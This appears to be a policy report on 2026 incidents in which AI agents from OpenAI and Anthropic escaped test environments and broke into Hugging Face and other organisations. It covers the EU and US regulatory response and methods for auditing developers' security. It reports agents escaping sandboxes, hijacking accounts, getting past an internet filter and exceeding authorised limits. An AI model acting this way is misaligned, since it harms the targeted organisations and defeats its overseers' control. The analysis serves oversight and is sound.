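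In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using agents that should have had no access to the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI described the attack a month later in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If The Straits Times' evidence about hijacked accounts is right, OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face accounts since May.

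On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests going back to April. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* traces the break-ins to a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner. The models should have been in a simulation but had a live internet connection. They used fairly simple methods, including guessing weak passwords. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

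Other developers had similar failures. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) listed Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. By 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also named Google DeepMind and some independent organisations that test models (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The agents' targets included companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the US. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the incidents involving OpenAI's agents included access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

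In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On 20 September, another of its agents got past an internet filter during a training run and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The delay was much shorter than in the spring and summer cases.

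European Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their July disclosures before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This does not establish whether the companies met the five-day deadline in the EU's code of practice. If OpenAI first became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, it had until 25 July. Anthropic's deadline depends on when it noticed break-ins that may have been months old.

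### The first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. It first used them later that month, very likely on 24 August, to request information from AI developers about their security practices. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and it fits the press reports. Borak reported the requests on 26 August, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the same day that the Commission had acted "this week". Mondaq's date of 29 August is therefore too late.

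Sources also differ on whether companies had to reply. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but according to Mätzler they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading answer. Euractiv reports that companies have a legal duty to answer these particular requests, but if one does not, the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company only if it ignores that too. On the best reading, the August requests were binding but had no immediate penalty for silence. The Commission had held the power to request information for three weeks and used the milder form of it.

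The Commission sent the security questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that other developers did not receive them because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. The figure of more than 30 companies that often appears in news reports includes those that received questions about copyright and training data, so it is not the number of developers asked about security. The recipients included several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

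Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models, online and physically, against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with security recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

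In August, the Commission asked developers how well they guard their models against theft, as well as about the escaped agents that had made headlines that summer. Asking about theft without waiting for one to happen was a small step towards enforcement before an incident, although the requests relied on companies to describe their own security.

### From October to December

On 9 October, Virkkunen publicly named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the European Commission, held a special meeting the same day. According to the Commission, the panel discussed loss-of-control incidents, how well developers can monitor their models, and AI systems that improve themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, the experts warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful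 models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

That report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), appeared on 14 October and linked the requests to the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Bloomberg later wrote that the Commission had contacted the companies in October, but the Commission probably sent no new request that month. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company, and there is good evidence that the second dates from November.

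Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that on 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). This was nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected Europe, and which models were involved. It also asked how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

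Virkkunen said the reason for the new questions was that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The code's reporting deadlines start only once a company notices an incident, so if she is right, a company can meet them and still leave the regulator uninformed for months.

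The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December but perhaps not until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found either company in breach of the law, and it had imposed no sanction over the incidents by then.

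Some outsiders want the Commission to go much further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to use the Act's full range of measures, including evaluations, fines and removing models from the market. They also objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

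### Does the AI Act apply during testing?

The Commission may have difficulty penalising anyone for the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests. Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

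Developers can also cite Recital 97, under which the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that a company uses purely internally, as long as the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. That last condition may limit how much the recital helps them, because an agent that hijacks someone's account probably does affect that person's rights, even if the company meant to keep the model to itself.

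A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, offered a compromise in which the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but it would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

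The comparison makes sense as policy, but the Act's wording supports it less well. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service, and the Act defines both in terms of supplying something for use. A developer whose agent breaks into a company has not supplied the agent to that company. The Commission would therefore have to persuade a court that harm to the EU market can end the exemption even when the provider has not released anything.

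Bloomberg's sources described an argument that seems stronger, which is that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. Including development would be odd if the Act never applied before release. A developer could answer that Article 2 sets the limits of the whole Act, so "development" in Article 55 must mean further work on a model already on the market. Both readings are arguable, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

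The Commission could also argue that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and that Anthropic's models attacked real companies over a live connection. This argument looks weak for an accidental escape, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these attacks. It might work against a company that knowingly released an experimental agent onto the internet.

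The exemption for work done before a model's release may not cover some of the models. Euronews treated both companies' incidents as having happened before the models reached the EU market, but Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's break-ins involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 as well as an internal model. If Anthropic was already selling one of these models in the EU at the time of the test, it would have trouble relying on the exemption. The Commission might then have a stronger case over that test than over the attack on Hugging Face.

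The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for incidents that happened before its enforcement powers began. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins happened when the security duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them, a gap that Tech Policy Press noted shortly before it closed. The Commission could reply that the companies were already breaking a duty in force. OpenAI's incident of 20 September happened after enforcement began, so this defence would not cover it, although the research exemption might.

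The outcome also matters for model weights. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Act does not require a developer to protect a new model's weights until launch. The weights may have existed for months by then, and a thief might well prefer a model that nobody else can use yet. The code of practice has rules for protecting weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that signing it did not extend the Act to their internal research.

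Even if its compromise succeeds in court, the Commission would largely give up its power to fine a company for poor security around unreleased models before anything goes wrong. Under the official's approach, it would not enforce the Act during testing and would intervene only when a model gets out. It is also hard to see how this approach would cover ordinary theft, where the model does not escape by itself and the thief may never use it in Europe.

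### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The summer's events later became part of the inquiry. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, wrote that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents. These demands work much like subpoenas.

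The FTC's demands for documents are an early step and do not show that it believes either company broke the law. The immediate victims were mostly organisations, so injury to consumers would be hard to prove. Deception looks easier to prove if the FTC finds that a company broke a public promise about isolated testing.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Senate inquiry can embarrass a company and uncover documents, but it can't impose a regulatory fine.

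Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states were also investigating, but ECO's account of her remarks doesn't name them. California's Attorney General could use SB 53 against a developer that had not followed its own framework. The law's reporting duty would be harder to apply to a break-in that injured nobody. Its clause on models that deceive their developers might apply, but that clause exempts tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI would probably point out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test of hacking.

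A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under an older law, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The law is aimed at people who knowingly access a computer without permission, so the nonprofit will have to address the fact that OpenAI didn't find out what its agents had done until 20 July. If a court decides that a company is responsible for agents it started and failed to contain, victims of later escapes might not have to wait for a regulator to act.

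### What companies changed before any penalty

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

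After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI promised to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Meta also delayed a model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns.

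| Date in 2026 | Incidents and company decisions | Steps by regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins | |
| 2 August | | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | |
| 24 August | | The Commission sends its first requests |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports its own pauses | |
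| 20–25 September | An OpenAI agent gets past an internet filter, and OpenAI announces a wider pause | |
| 30 September | | The FTC confirms its inquiry |
| 14 October | | The FTC demands documents |
| 6 November | | The Commission asks about specific incidents |

The order of events suggests that the incidents did more than regulators to prompt the pauses. OpenAI announced its August pause six days before the Commission's first requests, and its September pause came within five days of a new failure. The companies also had reasons besides regulation to act quickly. They were attracting bad publicity, could expect lawsuits, and had just learned that they did not control their own test environments, which is an engineering problem regardless of the law.

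The threat of enforcement may still have played some part. The Commission's powers had taken effect two weeks before OpenAI's first announcement, and both companies had briefed officials before going public. A company that expects an investigation has good reason to show that it took an incident seriously, since the Commission can consider the gravity and duration of a breach when it sets a fine. This motive is hard to separate from the others, and company announcements are poor evidence of motive. The record does show that developers can make expensive changes within weeks, without waiting for a penalty.

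The pauses also show the limits of leaving security to the companies. They chose which work to pause, and OpenAI would decide whether to resume after September based on its own confidence in the new safeguards. On 20 September, 23 days after the delayed training run could go ahead, one of its agents again gained access it should not have had. The August changes may still have prevented other incidents or helped OpenAI notice this one sooner. But the Commission had no assessment of its own to compare with OpenAI's judgement, and in November it was still asking how the company's safeguards had changed.

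### Pressure from Washington

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase tensions with the US. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) made a similar prediction when the enforcement powers began. When the developers themselves called for caution, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. He would be likely to attack an EU fine against two of the leading American developers.

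The Commission has moved slowly. It started with simple requests, took until November to ask detailed questions about incidents in July, and may not decide on formal proceedings until January. Pressure from Washington may be one reason, but there are other possible explanations. The legal basis is uncertain, the powers are new, and only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Agence Europe reported on them. Fear of Washington also did not stop the Commission from penalising American technology companies under other laws. In the last week of July, just before its AI powers began, the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on Big Tech companies, according to Fortune (2026). The Commission may still be more cautious about a law it has never tested in court.

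In November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one easier to reach. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. A friendlier Congress would not stop the president from retaliating against an EU fine, so the Democrats' win may help the Commission more with diplomacy than with enforcement.

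The accusation that the Commission is singling out American companies is fairly weak in these cases. The Commission also sent binding requests to Chinese developers, and the US consumer protection agency was demanding documents from the same two American companies before the Commission sent its detailed questions. These facts may not persuade the White House, but they give the Commission a better answer than it had in its disputes over social media and app stores.

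## How can a regulator tell whether a developer is secure?

In 2026, regulators got most of their information about developers' security from the developers, which is a poor basis for enforcement. When officials checked companies in other American industries that had largely vouched for their own security, they found serious weaknesses at nearly all of them. Outside auditors, inspectors and authorised hackers can learn much more, but they need access to systems that developers have good reasons to guard. Many outside assessors depend on the developers for that access, and some for their fees.

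### Seven ways to check

The table runs from the shallowest method to the deepest.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | That an executive will stand behind a claim | Honest mistakes and lies | None |
| Document requests | Whether policies, registers and reviews exist | Whether staff follow them | Copies of internal records |
| Incident reports | Failures the company noticed | Failures it did not notice, and weaknesses nobody has exploited yet | None beyond the report |
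| Whistleblowers | Concealment and ignored warnings | Problems that no employee knows about or dares to report | A safe channel for staff |
| Third-party audits | Whether practice meets the standard in the areas examined | Areas outside the agreed scope, and skilled deception | Records, logs, systems and staff |
| On-site inspection | Physical security, working habits, unregistered equipment | Weaknesses at other sites or deep in software | A right to enter offices and data centres |
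| Authorised penetration tests | That an attacker can get in by a particular route | Routes the testers did not try | Permission to attack live systems |

A company can sign a statement about its security with almost no effort. If the statement is false, the regulator may be able to penalize the company for that alone. But an executive who wrongly believes that every account uses multifactor login will sign in good faith, and the regulator won't learn that some accounts lack it.

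A regulator learns more from document requests if it asks for records that staff made for their own use. A dated review of who can read the weights is harder to fake than a "yes" on a questionnaire. Reports by a company's internal auditors would be especially useful, but a regulator can't count on finding any. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks and gave seven of them a score of zero for internal audit.

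Incident reports describe real failures, but a low number is ambiguous. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 American defence contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Pentagon, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). A contractor that reported nothing may have had strong defences or kept no logs that would show an intrusion.

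An employee can tell a regulator what the documents leave out, such as a warning that managers ignored. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protected channels for whistleblowers and, for the most demanding audits, cash rewards. Whistleblowers can help expose deliberate concealment, which cheaper methods rarely detect. But a regulator can't arrange for one to come forward, and an engineer who owns shares in the company has a financial reason to keep quiet.

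On-site inspectors may find an unrecorded copy of the model weights on a laptop. They learn most if they arrive unannounced, but that requires a legal right of entry, which the European Commission lacks in the United States.

In an authorised penetration test, specialists attack a company's systems with permission, much as nuclear regulators stage mock attacks on power plants. Mitch and colleagues include tests by government teams in the strictest regime they propose. A successful break-in is hard for a company to dispute, but a failed one proves less, because testers have a few weeks and a modest budget, while a state intelligence service can keep trying for years. A test can also miss weaknesses outside its agreed limits. Testers hired to attack only the servers that hold OpenAI's model weights, for example, would not have tried its community forum.

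### What officials found when they checked

The American health department relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments in the early years of HIPAA, its health records law, according to Mitch and colleagues. It then began to audit them. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) covers 166 organisations, mostly doctors' practices, pharmacies and hospitals, and 41 of the contractors that handle data for them. The office chose them at random from pools of different kinds of organisation, excluding any it was already investigating.

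Auditors checked 63 of the 166 organisations on two basic security duties: risk analysis (working out what could go wrong with patients' electronic records) and risk management (acting on the results). Each organisation had ten business days to send its documents. Auditors then scored it from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt).

On risk analysis, 54 of the 63 scored 3 or worse and none scored 1. On risk management, 59 scored 3 or worse, and 16 of those scored 5. The contractors did little better, and 88% of them failed on risk management, according to Healthcare Innovation's *OCR HIPAA Audit Report Highlights Risk Management Shortcomings* (2020).

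These auditors read documents and did not test computers, so some organisations may have had better security than their paperwork suggested, and others worse. Harsh marking doesn't seem to explain the poor scores, since 73 of the 103 organisations that the office checked on other duties scored 1 or 2 for telling patients about data breaches on time.

The Pentagon's inspector general examined actual security controls, but at far fewer companies. The Pentagon had let defence contractors attest that they applied the required controls to sensitive but unclassified information. The inspector general's staff picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17 because their contracts had expired or they did not keep such information on their own systems. The staff found deficiencies at the remaining nine, including in multifactor login, password strength,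 handling known software flaws and protecting data on removable drives.

The sample was not random, so nobody can infer from it what share of the 12,075 had similar problems. The findings about the Pentagon itself are at least as useful to a regulator of AI developers. Contracting offices had no process to verify that contractors had the required controls, and they did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. In one case, classified information was left unprotected on a commercial cloud service for almost two years. The Pentagon has since required many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they win a contract.

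Automated checks can also pass insecure systems. Shops that accept payment cards online can get a security certificate after an approved company scans their website. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested six commercial scanners on a mock online shop to which they could add 35 known weaknesses. None of the scanners fully followed the industry's scanning rules, and some certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The researchers then used their own scanner on 1,203 real shopping websites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have prevented certification.

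A frontier developer has more money and far better engineers than a small medical practice. But defence contractors with million-dollar contracts had not consistently applied multifactor login, a measure in RAND's lowest security level, and lack of skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If nobody checks, a company has little reason to spend time on a control that customers never see. A regulator should therefore treat a developer's unverified statement as a claim to test, even without reason to suspect the developer of lying.

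### One claim, from standard to remedy

Suppose a developer says that no single employee can copy its model weights. The steps in this hypothetical case broadly follow the audit process that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

The auditor first has to make the claim testable. "Employee" should include contractors and the cloud company's administrators. "Weights" should include unreleased models and versions the developer saves partway through training. "Copy" should mean any transfer to a place that isn't on the developer's register of approved storage. The standard would then require two people to approve every such transfer, with neither able to act as the other. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted, detailed audit criteria for frontier AI, so the auditor would probably have to assemble this standard from the developer's own framework, the EU code and RAND's benchmarks.

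Next, the auditor asks for evidence: the storage register, a list of all accounts that can read the weights, the software rules that require a second approval, and six months of access logs. Direct exports from the systems are better evidence than a spreadsheet that staff prepared for the audit. The auditor also compares the register with records of chip use. If the developer used thousands of chips for a training run in May and the register shows no weights from it, the developer has to explain where they are.

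A single exception would disprove a developer's claim that no account can copy the weights without a second approval, so checking a sample of accounts, as auditors often do, is a poor way to test it. Suppose 200 accounts can read the weights and five of them can copy the weights without a second approval. An auditor who checks 20 accounts at random has about a 59% chance of missing all five. If only one account has the flaw, the chance of missing it is 90%. The auditor should check all 200, which a short script can do in minutes. Sampling makes more sense for slow work, such as reading the reasons staff gave for past transfers and asking them whether the reasons were true.

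The script finds nothing wrong. The auditor then tries to break the two-person rule, using a decoy file with the same size and protections as the real weights so that the test can't leak them. Several engineers each try to copy the decoy alone and fail. An administrator of the backup system succeeds, because nobody extended the rule from the main storage to the backups.

The auditor reports that the claim is false and explains why, who could have used the gap and for how long. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft, but it can't remove the finding by fixing the problem. The developer blocks all restores from backup that day and extends the two-person rule to backups within two weeks. Its most urgent task is to search the backup logs for earlier copies, since someone may already have taken the weights. The auditor then repeats the test. If the developer had refused, without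 a good reason, to hand over the backup logs, the auditor would have counted the refusal against it, as Brundage and colleagues propose and as financial auditors may do.

A finding that a developer is secure could become false the next day if the developer adopts a new storage system or changes its approval rules. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes.

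### How much confidence an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how sure an auditor can be of a conclusion. Unlike RAND's security levels, they do not measure security itself, so an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's security is terrible.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can still miss | Rough cost | Feasible from |
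|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Parts of the inner workings of important systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
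| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and records, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

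The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues made the forecasts in January 2026, assuming heavy investment by companies and funders. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An AAL-1 auditor would probably have accepted the claim about copying weights, because auditors at that level take most company statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor would have found the flaw if the backup system was among the systems examined. AAL-2 is therefore a sensible goal for security. AAL-2 audits are meant to catch neglect, and the failures at the defence contractors look more like neglect than fraud. A regulator who suspects that a developer is hiding something would need more than an AAL-2 audit.

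Auditors can also assess some systems correctly and still misjudge the company's overall security. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may protect its public service well while leaving its training systems or stored weights exposed. General security certificates, which some leading developers already hold, carry this risk. The methods behind them are mature, but outside checks on the protection of model weights are much less developed. A regulator who receives a certificate should first ask which systems the auditor examined.

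### How much access auditors need

Developers resist giving auditors deep access because it can expose trade secrets and private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) examined whether auditors can make up for limited access with other resources. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal calculations each network could access, how many questions it could put to the model, and how large the network was, as a measure of computing power. For each combination of resources, they recorded the best score that any of their designs achieved. If two combinations give the same best score, an auditor can trade one resource for another, and the researchers call the terms of the trade an exchange rate.

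The value of access to a model's internals depended on the auditor's task. More questions and more computing power helped more than internal access did in measuring whether a model treats two groups of people differently. The first level of internal access was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, but deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not seen in training. Deep access was decisive in the third task, where a dishonest developer answered the auditor's question with the model's response to a different input.

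All three tasks concern a model's behaviour, so the exchange rates don't directly measure whether someone can steal its weights. But a similar trade is possible for security, where a developer that won't let auditors into a data centre could offer complete access logs and a supervised test instead. A regulator should be careful about accepting such substitutes, though, because deep access mattered most when the developer was cheating.

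The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had very little access. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked through seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They were investigating one incident rather than conducting an audit, and they still established a good deal about what the agents did. But six days is shorter than even an AAL-1 audit normally takes, and a fixed list of questions leaves little room to pursue unexpected findings.

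### When the company pays its auditor

Outside assessors of AI models rely on a mix of charitable funding and payments from developers. Developers usually choose the assessor and negotiate the contract in private. Brundage and colleagues point out that an assessor may soften its criticism even when its fee doesn't depend on the result, because it wants the next contract or access to the next model. A non-profit that takes no fee can face the same pressure to keep its access.

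Auditors in other professions limit this conflict by disclosing their financial ties, waiting for a period before moving between an audit firm and a client, and avoiding selling advice to companies they audit. Some rules treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that specialises in frontier AI may be unable to stay under that limit because it has only a handful of possible clients.

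The best evidence that auditors' behaviour depends on how they are chosen, paid and checked comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors according to their accuracy.

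Under the usual system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The new system also led the plants to reduce their pollution.

Random assignment and central payment should transfer fairly well to computer security, because they address a motive that AI auditors share. Repeat checks are harder to transfer. A second team can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and compare the results, but no single number measures a developer's security, and two competent auditors may honestly disagree about it. A second team of security auditors would also need its own sensitive access. Repeat checks would work best on narrow facts, such as how many accounts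 can read the weights. The researchers changed several things at once, so their results don't show how well random assignment or central payment would work without repeat checks.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to share among its auditors, while the EU's rules for the most capable models cover only a few companies. With so few, random assignment could easily give a developer an auditor who recently worked for a rival. A regulator could instead draw from a short list of qualified auditors without such conflicts and pay them from a levy on all developers. Brundage and colleagues mention levies, funds run by regulators and payment by insurers as options, but think there is too little evidence to choose among them.

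### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. As in an AAL-3 audit, an evaluator who is present all year can see decisions as managers make them and notice when practice drifts from policy.

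But working inside a company doesn't give an evaluator the authority of an AAL-3 auditor, who can examine any system and is paid by someone other than the company. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may come to see problems as the staff do, and a company that has only pledged to host them can end the arrangement. Where they sit in the company also matters for security, because someone who spends the year testing models may never meet the administrator who can restore a backup of the weights.

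Embedded evaluators would be more useful to a regulator if they could report to it directly and the company had to give the regulator a reason for dismissing them. They could then pass on problems that a yearly audit would miss. An outside auditor should still check their work from time to time.

### How much to publish

Companies and outsiders disagree about who should see an audit's results. A developer can reasonably say that publishing a list of its weaknesses would help attackers. An auditor may also want to keep some test methods private so that companies can't prepare for them. And a company that expects bad headlines has a reason to limit what it shows the auditor. But customers and legislators can't rely on an audit if the company decides what they learn about it.

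Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove. METR has already tried something similar. It read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

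This is a sensible division, but the regulator should get the full report in every case. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to be able to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for an open security hole, but a summary that mentions only the repaired system would make a careless developer look the same as a careful one. The summary could give the number and seriousness of the problems and how long each took to fix, without enough detail to help an attacker.

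### Auditors as targets

Developers also object that every auditor with sensitive access gives attackers another way in. This objection is serious because many assessors are small and can't match a large developer's security budget. METR employs roughly 21 to 50 people, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, employs about 15 to 20. If one auditor served several developers, an intelligence service could learn the weaknesses of all of them by breaking into a single office.

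Auditors can avoid much of this risk by not taking anything away. They can check who is able to copy the weights without having a copy themselves, and they can run the decoy-file test without the real weights. They can work at the developer's premises on its monitored computers, as advisers to companies planning a merger sometimes do when they review a rival's secrets. The developer can also split the work, so that the person who examines the backups never sees the network plans. When auditors have to test the model itself, secure hardware can hide the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only with small systems not in commercial use.

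The audit report is harder to protect, because someone outside the company has to read it. Until the developer fixes the problems it describes, an attacker could use the report to break in. The regulator can read the most sensitive details only at the developer's premises, and it should have to meet a security standard itself before it receives anything.

The Commission can make a developer stop logging what evaluators do. This keeps the developer from learning the tests, but the developer might then fail to notice an intruder using an evaluator's account. An independent third party could keep the logs instead and show them to the developer only if something looks wrong. With precautions like these, an audit that finds an open route to the weights probably removes more risk than it adds. This is less certain if a small auditor holds full copies of several developers' models, but few security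 questions would require that.

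## How far do limited staff and money restrict enforcement?

Regulators have enough people to keep track of a handful of frontier developers, but few who can test those developers' security. The European Commission's AI Office has at least two people in its safety unit for each company that makes the most capable models. By contrast, the American office that enforces health privacy had one investigator for about every 11,000 organisations in 2023. The number of staff therefore limits enforcement less in AI than in many industries. Regulators will probably find it harder to hire security engineers, pay for long court cases and learn what intelligence agencies know about the attackers.

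### Four shortages and the steps they slow

A case usually starts with officials drafting questions, reading the answers and requesting whatever is missing. If a regulator has too few people, replies can sit unread while a security weakness stays unfixed. This shortage is the easiest to fix because the work doesn't require rare skills. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists among its posts paralegals to organise evidence and operations staff to sort incoming messages and flag missed deadlines.

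A shortage of technical skill slows the next step, checking whether the developer's answers are true. A lawyer can confirm that a developer has sent a list of the accounts that can read its weights, but noticing that the list leaves out the backup system probably takes an engineer. A regulator without an engineer has to take the developer's word or wait for a contractor.

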